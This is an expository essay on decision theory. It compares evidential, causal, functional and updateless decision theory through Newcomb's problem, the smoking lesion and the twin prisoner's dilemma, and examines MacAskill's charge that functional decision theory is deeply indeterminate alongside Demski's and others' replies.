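# Deep indeterminacy in decision problems: a problem for functional decision theory or for every decision theory?

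## The decision theories and the charge of indeterminacy

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her acts will lead to. According to most theories, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Each probability is supposed to be how likely the outcome is *if* she performs the act, and philosophers have interpreted that "if" in several ways.

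A decision problem is deeply indeterminate when no fact settles the link between act and outcome that a decision theory needs. This differs from ignorance, where the agent could in principle discover the fact. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that such indeterminacy undermines functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Abram Demski, who researches related theories, replied that the underlying problem also affects FDT's rivals. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the theories, which are usually introduced through a puzzle where they recommend different acts.

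### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). A predictor, meaning whoever or whatever forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the outcomes accordingly, has already filled the boxes and left. It put the million in B if it expected her to take only B, and left B empty if it expected her to take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor's past forecasts were right 99% of the time, the agent knows all of this, and dollars stand in for utility.

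| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But given the predictor's record, nearly all one-boxers end up in the top-left cell and nearly all two-boxers in the bottom-right.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by its expected utility conditional on choosing it, so the calculation uses the predictor's accuracy. Given that the agent takes one box, B is full with probability 0.99, and one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, B is full with probability 0.01, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT favors one-boxing even with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing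 is worth r × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever r exceeds 0.5005.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The agent's choice cannot influence the contents of B, because the predictor settled them beforehand. Her credence (degree of belief) that B is full, p, is therefore the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. A good predictor can follow this reasoning and will usually have left B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000.

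One-boxers regard that last fact as a refutation. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent may still have good reason to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). The debate has lasted more than half a century, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus on which theory captures rational behavior, partly because authors use different notations and leave key concepts undefined.

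### Three formulas and what they suppose

The theories look very similar when written in the same notation. The formulas below adapt those in Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

| Theory | Expected utility of act a | What the agent supposes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Σₛ P(s ∣ a) · U(a, s) | that she does in fact choose a |
| CDT | Σₛ P(a □→ s) · U(a, s) | that she were to do a |
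| FDT | Σₛ P((δ = a) □→ s) · U(a, s) | that her decision function were to have a as its output |

Here a is the act under evaluation and s is a state of the world, such as "box B is full." U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that a and s together produce, and Σₛ sums over all states. P is the agent's credence, and P(s ∣ a) is her credence in s given a, which is her credence in both s and a divided by her credence in a. The arrow □→ forms a counterfactual, so P(a □→ s) is her credence that s would obtain if she did a. Her decision function, δ, takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and outputs an act, and "δ = a" means that its output on her present input is a.

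The three rows have the same utilities and summation and differ only in the supposition inside P. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point using a theorem of James Joyce's, which leaves open the perspective from which an agent should assess what would follow from her acts. EDT, CDT and FDT then specify that perspective in three different ways.

A graph with variables as nodes and arrows for dependence also shows how the last two theories differ. Judea Pearl's method for causal graphs is to set one variable by hand, recompute everything downstream of it, and leave the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function, which lies upstream of the act and may lie upstream of other things too. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares (2020) summarize this difference with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm,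 not on your action" in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

In most of life, everything that correlates with an act does so because the act causes it, and the three formulas give equal sums. In Newcomb's problem the sums are not all equal, and FDT's match EDT's, at $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so if the function's output were "one box," the model would very probably have yielded "one box" as well, and B would be full with probability 0.99. FDT justifies these sums by what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, a relation between two processes whose outputs would vary together because they compute the same or a related function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so.

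### The smoking lesion

There would be little point in having FDT if it always agreed with EDT. The standard case for separating them is the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also causes cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

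This problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing and cancer in place of an empty box. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so the agent refrains. CDT values smoking at $1,000 more than refraining, whatever her credence that she will get cancer, so she smokes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who did much to establish CDT, concluded that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain.

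FDT treats the two problems differently. It has the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because a predictor contains a model of her decision function and a lesion does not. If the function had a different output, the forecast would be different too, but the lesion would be the same. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a thought experiment about binding commitments. A CDT agent offered the chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast would accept, since the commitment would cause the box to be full. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since that commitment would not affect whether she gets cancer. So even by CDT's standards, the two problems must differ in some way.

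The formal derivation takes more work than the informal one. An agent who knew her own tastes would already have strong evidence about whether she has the lesion, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to stipulate that she cannot inspect them. She might be running the decision function of someone who enjoys smoking or that of someone who does not. If she assigns probability p to having the lesion, the expected value of smoking is higher by p × $1,000, because the output of the smoking-lover's function only matters if she is running that function.

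This stipulation is awkward, and it gives defenders of EDT a way out. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more by smoking and EDT permits it. The same reasoning makes EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it, whereas Sjölander uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial. The problem is therefore a poor argument against EDT, but it does show where FDT draws the line between predictors and lesions. MacAskill's objection concerns whether any such line exists.

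A fourth relevant theory is updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might observe, and UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior, before she takes her observations into account. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with CDT and EDT, which have her revise her beliefs first and then look for the best act in the situation she finds herself in. UDT is still under development, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines several versions of it.

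### Ignorance, instability and missing facts

Some difficulties for a decision theory resemble deep indeterminacy but are distinct from it. The most familiar is ordinary uncertainty. A friend tosses a coin, covers it with a cup, and invites the agent to bet on heads. The agent does not know how the coin landed, but it landed either heads or tails, and she could find out by lifting the cup. The contents of box B are uncertain in the same way. Expected utility is designed for such cases, and the CDT calculation above represents this uncertainty with the probability p.

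Instability is stranger, and the classic case is Death in Damascus. Gibbard and Harper introduced it in 1978, and Levinstein and Soares work through it with numbers. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay where he is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000. He dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death chose a city yesterday based on a forecast of the man's choice, and Death's forecasts are perfect.

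Suppose the man is 90% confident that he will stay. Then he is also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. On CDT, staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so he ought to flee. But as he becomes more confident that he will flee, he also becomes more confident that Death will be where he flees to. At 90% confidence that he will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99. Each time he leans toward one act, the other looks better. His deliberation settles only when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, at which point both acts are worth $499.50 and CDT ranks them equally. Causal decision theorists disagree about what follows. Joyce holds that the man may then do either, while Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what he should believe about his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the general problem as open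 and as a reason to extend CDT rather than abandon it. EDT and FDT avoid this difficulty. On both theories, the man expects to meet Death wherever he goes, so he stays and saves the dollar.

No fact is missing from the story. Death is already bound for one city or the other, the causal structure is clear, and CDT gives each act an exact value for any given credence. The agent wavers because their credence about Death's destination keeps changing.

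For an example of deep indeterminacy, suppose instead that the friend offers to toss the coin only if the agent accepts the bet. The agent declines, so the coin is never tossed. If coin tosses are truly a matter of chance, no inspection of the coin or its surroundings would reveal whether it would have landed heads. The conditional "if she were to toss it, it would land heads" may be false or indeterminate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and so may the matching conditional about tails. The credences that CDT's formula calls for would then fail to add up to one, or would not exist at all. This need not defeat CDT, since Brian Skyrms and David Lewis both formulated versions that do without probabilities of such conditionals, and most people would happily use a probability of one half. But the case is different in kind from the coin under the cup, because an agent who knew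 every fact would know how the covered coin landed but still not know how the untossed coin would have landed.

### MacAskill's charge and Demski's reply

MacAskill wrote his critique because FDT had a large following in the online "rationality community" but almost none among academic decision theorists, who had said little about it in public. He objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option the agent knows is worse, as in his example of a box containing a live bomb; that it doesn't recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem; and that its recommendations change abruptly as a mere regularity in nature gradually becomes a predictor. He also objects that FDT is "deeply indeterminate", and presents this as a problem that would remain even if FDT's defenders could answer his other objections.

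MacAskill's argument starts from the distinction between predictors and lesions. FDT counts the correlation between the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast because both come from the same algorithm, and it ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer because they do not. MacAskill denies that there is an objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He thinks it depends on how one chooses to interpret their inputs and outputs, as with two calculators whose displays differ only by a minus sign. If the predictor's simulation is interpreted as running the agent's algorithm, FDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If it is interpreted some other way, the contents of box B no longer vary with her decision, so two-boxing leads by $1,000, as in CDT. If neither interpretation is the correct one, FDT has no verdict in the problem that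 was supposed to motivate it. MacAskill adds that replacing "the same algorithm" with "a similar algorithm" would not help, since similarity depends on interpretation in the same way.

In this argument, the missing element is a fact about which processes vary with the choice. A theory may also lack a meaning for "if I chose otherwise." Suppose everyone agreed that the predictor runs the agent's decision function, and suppose the function in fact outputs "one box." To evaluate two-boxing, the FDT agent must ask what would be so if the output were "two boxes." But a mathematical function has its outputs necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336, so she is asking about an impossibility. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. MacAskill complains that without an account of these conditionals FDT is less a decision theory than "a promissory note,"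 and Wolfgang Schwarz raised a similar worry earlier in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

The two gaps are independent, since one could settle which processes run the agent's algorithm without knowing what to make of a false equation, or understand false equations without knowing which parts of the world they bear on. FDT's proponents admit to both. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, and they describe working out subjunctive dependencies from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. Levinstein and Soares concede that there is no full theory of these counterfactuals or of what makes two algorithms similar. But they regard the theory as unfinished and do not concede that the facts it needs are absent. MacAskill thinks there may be no such facts, although he allows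 that "very major work" might produce a version of FDT that escapes the problem.

In a comment on the *Critique*, Demski agrees that the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals is a big challenge for FDT. He says that "FDT" was always something of an umbrella term, vague partly by design, and points to UDT as a more concrete theory. He thinks UDT's aim is clear enough, namely to maximize expected value according to the agent's own prior. But he rejects the idea that FDT's rivals are free of the problems behind the indeterminacy. He describes FDT as an attempt to address those problems directly and says that other theories gloss over them.

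Demski directs the charge at both of FDT's main rivals, CDT and EDT. He argues that CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given, much as FDT takes the structure of subjunctive dependence as given, so CDT is no better founded until someone explains where causal structure comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares are less critical of CDT here, since they think that Pearl has explained causal structure well and that nobody has yet done the same for the wider relation of subjunctive dependence. In the same thread, Demski made the bolder argument that counterfactuals about physics are ultimately counterfactuals about mathematics, though he later withdrew it in that form. EDT is the more surprising target, because its formula contains only a conditional probability, with no counterfactual arrow and no mention of algorithms. Demski claims that EDT breaks down for an agent that is a computer program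 and can prove too much about what it will do.

Demski observes that Bayesians already accept some indeterminacy, since on their view no objective fact determines which probabilities an agent should start from. He suggests that logical counterfactuals might be subjective in the same way, but adds that "greater indeterminacy is still worse." Critics of FDT remain unpersuaded, and essays such as *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) still attack the theory seven years after MacAskill's.

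## Whether two physical processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill's objection depends on the claim that there is no fact of the matter about whether a predictor's model runs the agent's algorithm. He supports this claim with examples of machines much simpler than predictors.

### Two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign land. The foreign one shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever the ordinary one has it. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

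If the minus sign means the same in the foreign land as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then gives the negative of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. If foreigners instead put the sign in front of positive results and leave it off negative ones, both calculators have given the same answer in different notations, and they run the same algorithm. Each machine's circuits are the same under either interpretation. MacAskill concludes that the calculators are just two physical processes, and that there is no fact about which algorithm they run until someone interprets their inputs and outputs.

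A predictor's simulation is also a physical process, and someone has to interpret its final state as "one box" or "two boxes" before comparing it with the agent's choice. MacAskill considers the interpretation arbitrary, and FDT's recommendation changes with it.

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) gives a similar example, an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each of the three carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

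| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high means "true," the gate computes "and," because its output is true only when both inputs are. If low means "true," it computes "or." Neither labelling is better justified, so Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. They find that this kind of indeterminacy is very common but not universal. A gate that computes "not," for instance, still computes "not" when the labels are swapped.

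The gate is a better example of indeterminacy than the calculators. Fresco and colleagues require each label to mean the same thing on the inputs as on the outputs, whereas MacAskill's foreigners reverse the minus sign only on the display. Suppose they reversed it everywhere. Typing 6288 + 1048 would then mean adding −6288 and −1048, which gives −7336, and a foreigner would write that without a sign. The machine shows a sign, so it has given the negative of the right answer, just as it does on the ordinary reading. Requiring consistent labels therefore settles what the foreign calculator computes when it adds, but not what the gate computes. MacAskill needs only one predictor whose algorithm is unsettled in the same way as the gate's.

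*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* disputes even the gate's indeterminacy, arguing that once someone has specified how a device behaves at each voltage, nothing about its computation is left open. The two sides agree about the voltages but disagree about whether "and" and "or" are rival descriptions of them. FDT's defenders can use that agreement, but they first have to answer a worry from the opposite direction.

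### Rocks, walls and the US economy

MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to look for a theory of when a physical process performs a given computation. Most such theories map physical states to the states of an algorithm. There are usually many possible mappings, so a process may run a great many algorithms at once. For example, part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as an agent's decision algorithm. When the agent supposes that her algorithm had a different output, she must also suppose that the economy behaved differently. This could affect her expected utility far more than anything in the boxes, even though the economy seems irrelevant to her choice.

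This worry comes from triviality arguments, the best known of which Hilary Putnam published in 1988 as a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every finite-state automaton that takes no input. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. David Chalmers reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A rock between 12:00 and 12:07 can be matched to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. We can define "A" as all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" as all those in the second, fourth and sixth. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, exactly as the automaton does. A similar mapping would match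 the rock to any other automaton of this kind.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule this out. His deeper point was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By this he meant that nothing is a symbol, or a step in a program, unless an observer treats it as one. The wall example supports the worry about the economy, and the point about observers supports the argument from the calculators.

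Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock has only gone through the right sequence of states once. If an automaton's rules take state A to state B, a system running that automaton must be one that would go from A to B however it got to A. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because a slightly different environment would have sent it into some other state. The requirement also covers every transition in the automaton's rules, including those that never occur, and Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to those.

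Chalmers then finds that this requirement is weaker than it looks. A system that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings will satisfy all the conditionals for any automaton without inputs. Adding inputs makes this only slightly harder, since a system that has the right outward behavior, a dial, and a record of all its past inputs will run any automaton with that behavior. He therefore turns to automata whose states have several components, and requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Such imitations are still possible in principle, but they have to grow at every step. An imitation of an automaton with three components triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, which is impossible for any real rock, wall or economy. Chalmers concludes that whether a system runs a given complex automaton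 is an objective matter, and that few systems do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes another way to exclude the rock, proposed by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini in 2024. They require a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it stands for. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because its physical states carry too much information. Someone who knows the rock's exact physical state can tell that it is in the third minute, but someone who knows only that the automaton is in state A cannot.

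In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop objects to Chalmers that over a limited period every open system goes through the same steps as an automaton running a given program on a given input. If conscious experience depends on what actually happens in a system, it is hard to see why transitions that never occur should matter to it. This objection has some force against a theory of consciousness but very little against FDT. An FDT agent needs to know what the predictor's model would have done if she had decided otherwise, and she cannot learn this from a record of what it actually did. FDT therefore has reason to require Chalmers's conditionals even if a theory of mind does not.

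So Chalmers's reply does help FDT with the economy. For part of the economy to run the agent's decision algorithm, its components would have to affect one another as the parts of the algorithm do, for every input the algorithm might receive. MacAskill can still stipulate that this happens, but it would be an astonishing coincidence, and it would then be less obvious that an FDT agent should ignore the economy.

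The reply does not help with the gate. Both readings of it satisfy every conditional that Chalmers requires, because the table covers every possible input. Chalmers says there will be further restrictions on how physical inputs and outputs may correspond to abstract ones, but doesn't specify them. He also accepts that a single system usually runs several automata. Nearly everything runs some very simple ones, and his account is demanding only for complex ones. This leaves open how much detail FDT should include in the agent's algorithm. If the algorithm is just "given this problem, output one of two answers," far too many things run it. If it includes every step of her thinking, a predictor who uses a simplified model of her does not run it, so by FDT she should take both boxes.

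### Sameness up to relabelling

In 2019, a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* responded to the calculator example by saying that the two machines' algorithms are clearly isomorphic, whether or not they are the "same". Relabeling the inputs and outputs of one algorithm turns it into the other. The commenter argued that an agent can reason about isomorphic algorithms without deciding whether they are the same.

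To write this out, let f and g be two functions. Let α be a rule that pairs each input of f with exactly one input of g, and β a rule that pairs each output of f with exactly one output of g, with nothing left over on either side. Then f and g are isomorphic if some choice of α and β satisfies

β(f(x)) = g(α(x)) for every input x of f.

In other words, computing f and then translating the answer gives the same result as translating the question and then computing g. For the calculators, α leaves the question unchanged and β reverses the sign. If x is "6288 + 1048," the left side is β(7336) = −7336, and the right side is the foreign calculator's output, which is also −7336. The two readings of the gate are also isomorphic, with α and β both swapping "true" and "false."

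The commenter's example is a simulation that answers in French. When the agent outputs "two-box," her simulation outputs "deux boîtes," and when she outputs "one-box," it outputs "une boîte." She only has to compare these two pairs of outputs, and the pair in which both choose one box leads to the better outcome. FDT would still recommend taking one box even if the simulation printed "two boxes" for every one-boxer, as long as the predictor knew this and filled box B accordingly.

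This is a good reply to the argument from the calculators. MacAskill asks whether two processes match under a given interpretation, and the answer varies with the interpretation. The condition above requires a match under *some* interpretation, so whether two processes meet it does not depend on which interpretation we choose.

However, the condition is far too easy to satisfy. If α and β can be any pairings, two functions with finitely many inputs are isomorphic whenever they sort their inputs into groups of the same sizes. Suppose an agent's decision function covers four problems, and she takes one box in two of them and both boxes in the other two. A thermostat that distinguishes four temperatures and turns the heating on at the lower two computes an isomorphic function, so an agent who accepted the condition would think that the heating depended on her decision.

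The commenter suggested using only interpretations relevant to the problem. The agent and her simulation differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but none of these affects what is in the boxes. That explains why she can ignore these differences, but not why she can ignore the thermostat, since she may well care how warm she is.

Chalmers's requirements would exclude the thermostat, at least if the agent's algorithm includes the steps by which she reaches her decision. The two answers therefore work better together. Relabelling accounts for differences of notation, and requiring matching internal structure guards against accidental matches. Neither specifies the right level of detail for describing the processes.

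### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, a version of the theory that appeared online in July 2026, builds on the idea of relabelling but lets the agent choose the level of detail. It gives no general definition of when two algorithms are the same. A pragmatic FDT agent decides in four steps.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is her baseline.
2. She looks for isomorphisms that probably hold between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
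3. For each isomorphism, she finds the choice that would be best if the other process followed hers, allowing for the chance that it would not.
4. If the best of these beats the baseline, she adopts it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

The agent searches only for isomorphisms she can build, meaning those she can find and check with the methods people ordinarily use to judge whether two programs compute the same function. Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easiest cases. Identical code on different machines and different programs for the same task, such as two sorting methods, are the next easiest. When the agent cannot see inside a process, she can feed it a wide range of inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If someone claims to be a reliable predictor, she can check their record and run randomized trials.

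The isomorphism must also be exploitable, meaning that the agent understands it well enough to gain by acting on it. It need not cover everything the two processes do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent who plays against an exact copy of herself needs to know only that they will make the same choice, and under pragmatic FDT she cooperates. She also takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates her. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because no isomorphism connects her decision to the lesion. Nobody has found an exploitable isomorphism between an agent's brain and the US economy, so she ignores the economy too.

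FDT's supporters want these results, but it's less clear that the proposal can obtain them without the facts that MacAskill denies. If an isomorphism "holds" in the second step whenever the relabelling condition is true, the thermostat qualifies. The proposal has the stronger requirement that the other process would respond to a change in how the agent decides. The lesion fails this requirement because nobody has seen a lesion change in response to a decision, but a simulation that finished running yesterday doesn't change in response to today's decision either.

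Randomized trials could distinguish predictors from lesions. An experimenter could randomly assign people to become one-boxers or two-boxers before the predictor examines them, and the forecasts would follow the assignment. If the experimenter instead randomly assigned people to smoke or not, the assignment would not change who had the lesion. This is an experimental version of the thought experiment about binding commitments, and it doesn't require interpreting any symbols. It is the best answer so far to the claim that the line between predictors and lesions is arbitrary. But a causal decision theorist could accept the results and still deny that they matter to someone who chooses after the forecast.

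The proposal also makes the right choice depend on the agent's abilities. Suppose three agents each face a predictor who simulates them. The first can verify that the simulation matches her own decision process, so she takes one box. The second cannot, so she falls back on CDT and takes both. The third can tell whether she is inside the simulation, so she takes one box if she is and both if she isn't, and leaves with $1,001,000. The proposal's defender accepts this and thinks agents with different abilities may legitimately decide differently.

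Some relativity of this kind is harmless. Every theory in this debate makes the right choice depend on the agent's evidence, and the second agent might lack evidence that the first has. In that case, there is a fact about whether the simulation matches her decision process, but she doesn't know it. The proposal allows that a true isomorphism may be too hard for the agent to find. If MacAskill is right that there are no such facts, the verdict depends on which methods of checking she uses and how much evidence she demands, and someone has to choose those.

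Whether this is a serious defect depends on what a decision theory is for. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but players choose moves using rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Pragmatic FDT is more definite as a decision procedure than the original theory. It gives an agent with given methods and standards of evidence a verdict in Newcomb's problem, and the fallback ensures that she has a verdict wherever CDT gives one. As a criterion of rightness, it doesn't answer MacAskill's question, because it doesn't explain what makes an isomorphism hold when nobody has checked it.

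### Whether theories of mind need the same facts

In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski says he is happy for FDT to need facts about which algorithms physical processes run, because he needs those facts anyway, partly for the philosophy of mind. On a computationalist view, whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations occur in it, and its material matters only insofar as it carries them out. Someone who denies that there are facts about computation cannot hold this view.

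His other reason is anthropic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which observer one is. An agent in front of two boxes might wonder whether she is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. To assign a probability to each, she has to know whether the simulation runs the kind of computation that would give it experiences like hers.

Searle accepts the connection between computation and mind that Demski describes, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that since computation depends on an observer, calling the brain a digital computer cannot be a discovery about how it works. Demski's reply shows that MacAskill's premise creates problems well outside decision theory, but they are not problems for a philosopher who rejects computationalism.

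Even a computationalist needs more from an account of computation for FDT than for a theory of mind. Chalmers accepts that one physical system can run several complex automata, and suggests that it might then have several minds. He attributes the mind to the system together with a particular automaton, so he does not have to choose among the automata. But an agent in Newcomb's problem has to choose among the algorithms if her brain runs several and the predictor's model shares only some of them. FDT may then recommend one box on the basis of one algorithm and both boxes on the basis of another. Demski agrees with MacAskill that a satisfactory account of computation should not imply that physical processes run very many algorithms at once, so he asks for more than Chalmers provides.

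Cognitive science offers FDT some help. Fresco and colleagues think brain cells are often indeterminate in the same way as their gate, and advise scientists to look at the surrounding structures to work out which computation explains an animal's behavior. In a later paper, *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf compare three ways to identify a system's computation: by its physical properties, by what its states represent, or by its function in a wider system. They defend identifying it by function.

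The same approach would settle how to read a predictor's simulation. The simulation's final state is connected to whatever puts the money in box B, and the state that leads to a full box means "one box." This gives MacAskill's opponents a reason to reject his claim that the reading is arbitrary. But the approach would not show that the simulation reached that state by running the agent's own algorithm, because a predictor who relied on nationality would also have a state that leads to a full box.

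### Near-copies and the twin who diverges

So far the hard cases have involved machines or markets that differ greatly from the agent. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT has just as much trouble with people who closely resemble the agent. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against her brother, who thinks much as she does but not exactly. She can estimate how likely he is to cooperate given that she does. But FDT cannot rely on that estimate alone, because EDT relies on the same kind of estimate in the smoking lesion problem.

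Restricting the estimate to correlations between algorithms would exclude the lesion, which is not an algorithm. In response, Bentham's Bulldog modifies the case so that an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages their health and makes them more inclined to smoke. The agent's decision now correlates with the output of another algorithm, so under the restricted theory she should not smoke, even though smoking is no more harmful than before. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that goes beyond correlation, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is one.

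The randomized experiment partly answers the question. If an experimenter changed how people decide about smoking, the algorithm that checks for lesions would still find the same lesions, so the agent can disregard that algorithm. But the experiment gives the wrong result for the brother, because changing how one sibling makes decisions has no effect on the other. The same is true of two calculators that different companies built independently, and Yudkowsky and Soares used a pair of distant calculators to explain subjunctive dependence. The experiment works for predictors and for copies made after the experimenter steps in, because at some point one process becomes the model for another. This never happens with siblings, so FDT still has no measure of similarity for them.

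In Bentham's Bulldog's most unusual case, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who is psychologically identical to her at every moment until they choose. The twin defects. If he runs a different algorithm from hers, his choice doesn't depend on hers, and under FDT she should defect. But if she defects, the two have been alike throughout, which suggests that they run the same algorithm, and then under FDT she should cooperate. If she cooperates, their choices differ, which suggests that their algorithms differ, and she should have defected.

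An obvious objection is that the agent cannot respond to her twin's choice while running the same algorithm as he does. Bentham's Bulldog replies that she does not need to know what he chose, because the question is which act she has most reason to perform given all the facts, including those she is unaware of.

The paradox depends on letting her choice determine whether the algorithms are the same. Suppose first that the twins' shared psychology and the problem they face fix what each will do. Then they will do the same thing, and since he defects, so will she. FDT still recommends that she cooperate, because if their shared function had output "cooperate", both would have cooperated. She will not follow this advice, but it stays the same whatever she does, and it does not involve the case in which she cooperates and he defects.

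Now suppose the twins' shared psychology leaves the choice open, perhaps because chance plays a part at the last moment. Then there may be no fact, before they choose, about whether they will act alike. A defender of FDT could treat them as sharing a function whose output is a probability of cooperating, and have the agent ask which probability would be best for both twins to have. This would avoid the paradox, but the theory would then evaluate probabilities of acting rather than acts. If we instead describe the twins by functions that output definite acts, the case is deeply indeterminate, and this indeterminacy does not depend on how anyone interprets symbols.

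When the agents' psychology does fix the choice, FDT gives a consistent answer, but it relies on a counterpossible, because the agent has to suppose that a function that in fact outputs "defect" had output "cooperate" instead.

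## What would be so if a mathematical function had a different output

Two copies of the same deterministic computer program play a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot communicate, each cares only about its own payoff, and each knows that the other is a copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the first player these payoffs:

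| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent holds fixed the probability p that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1. An FDT agent reasons that a single function determines both choices. She gets 2 if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect," so she cooperates.

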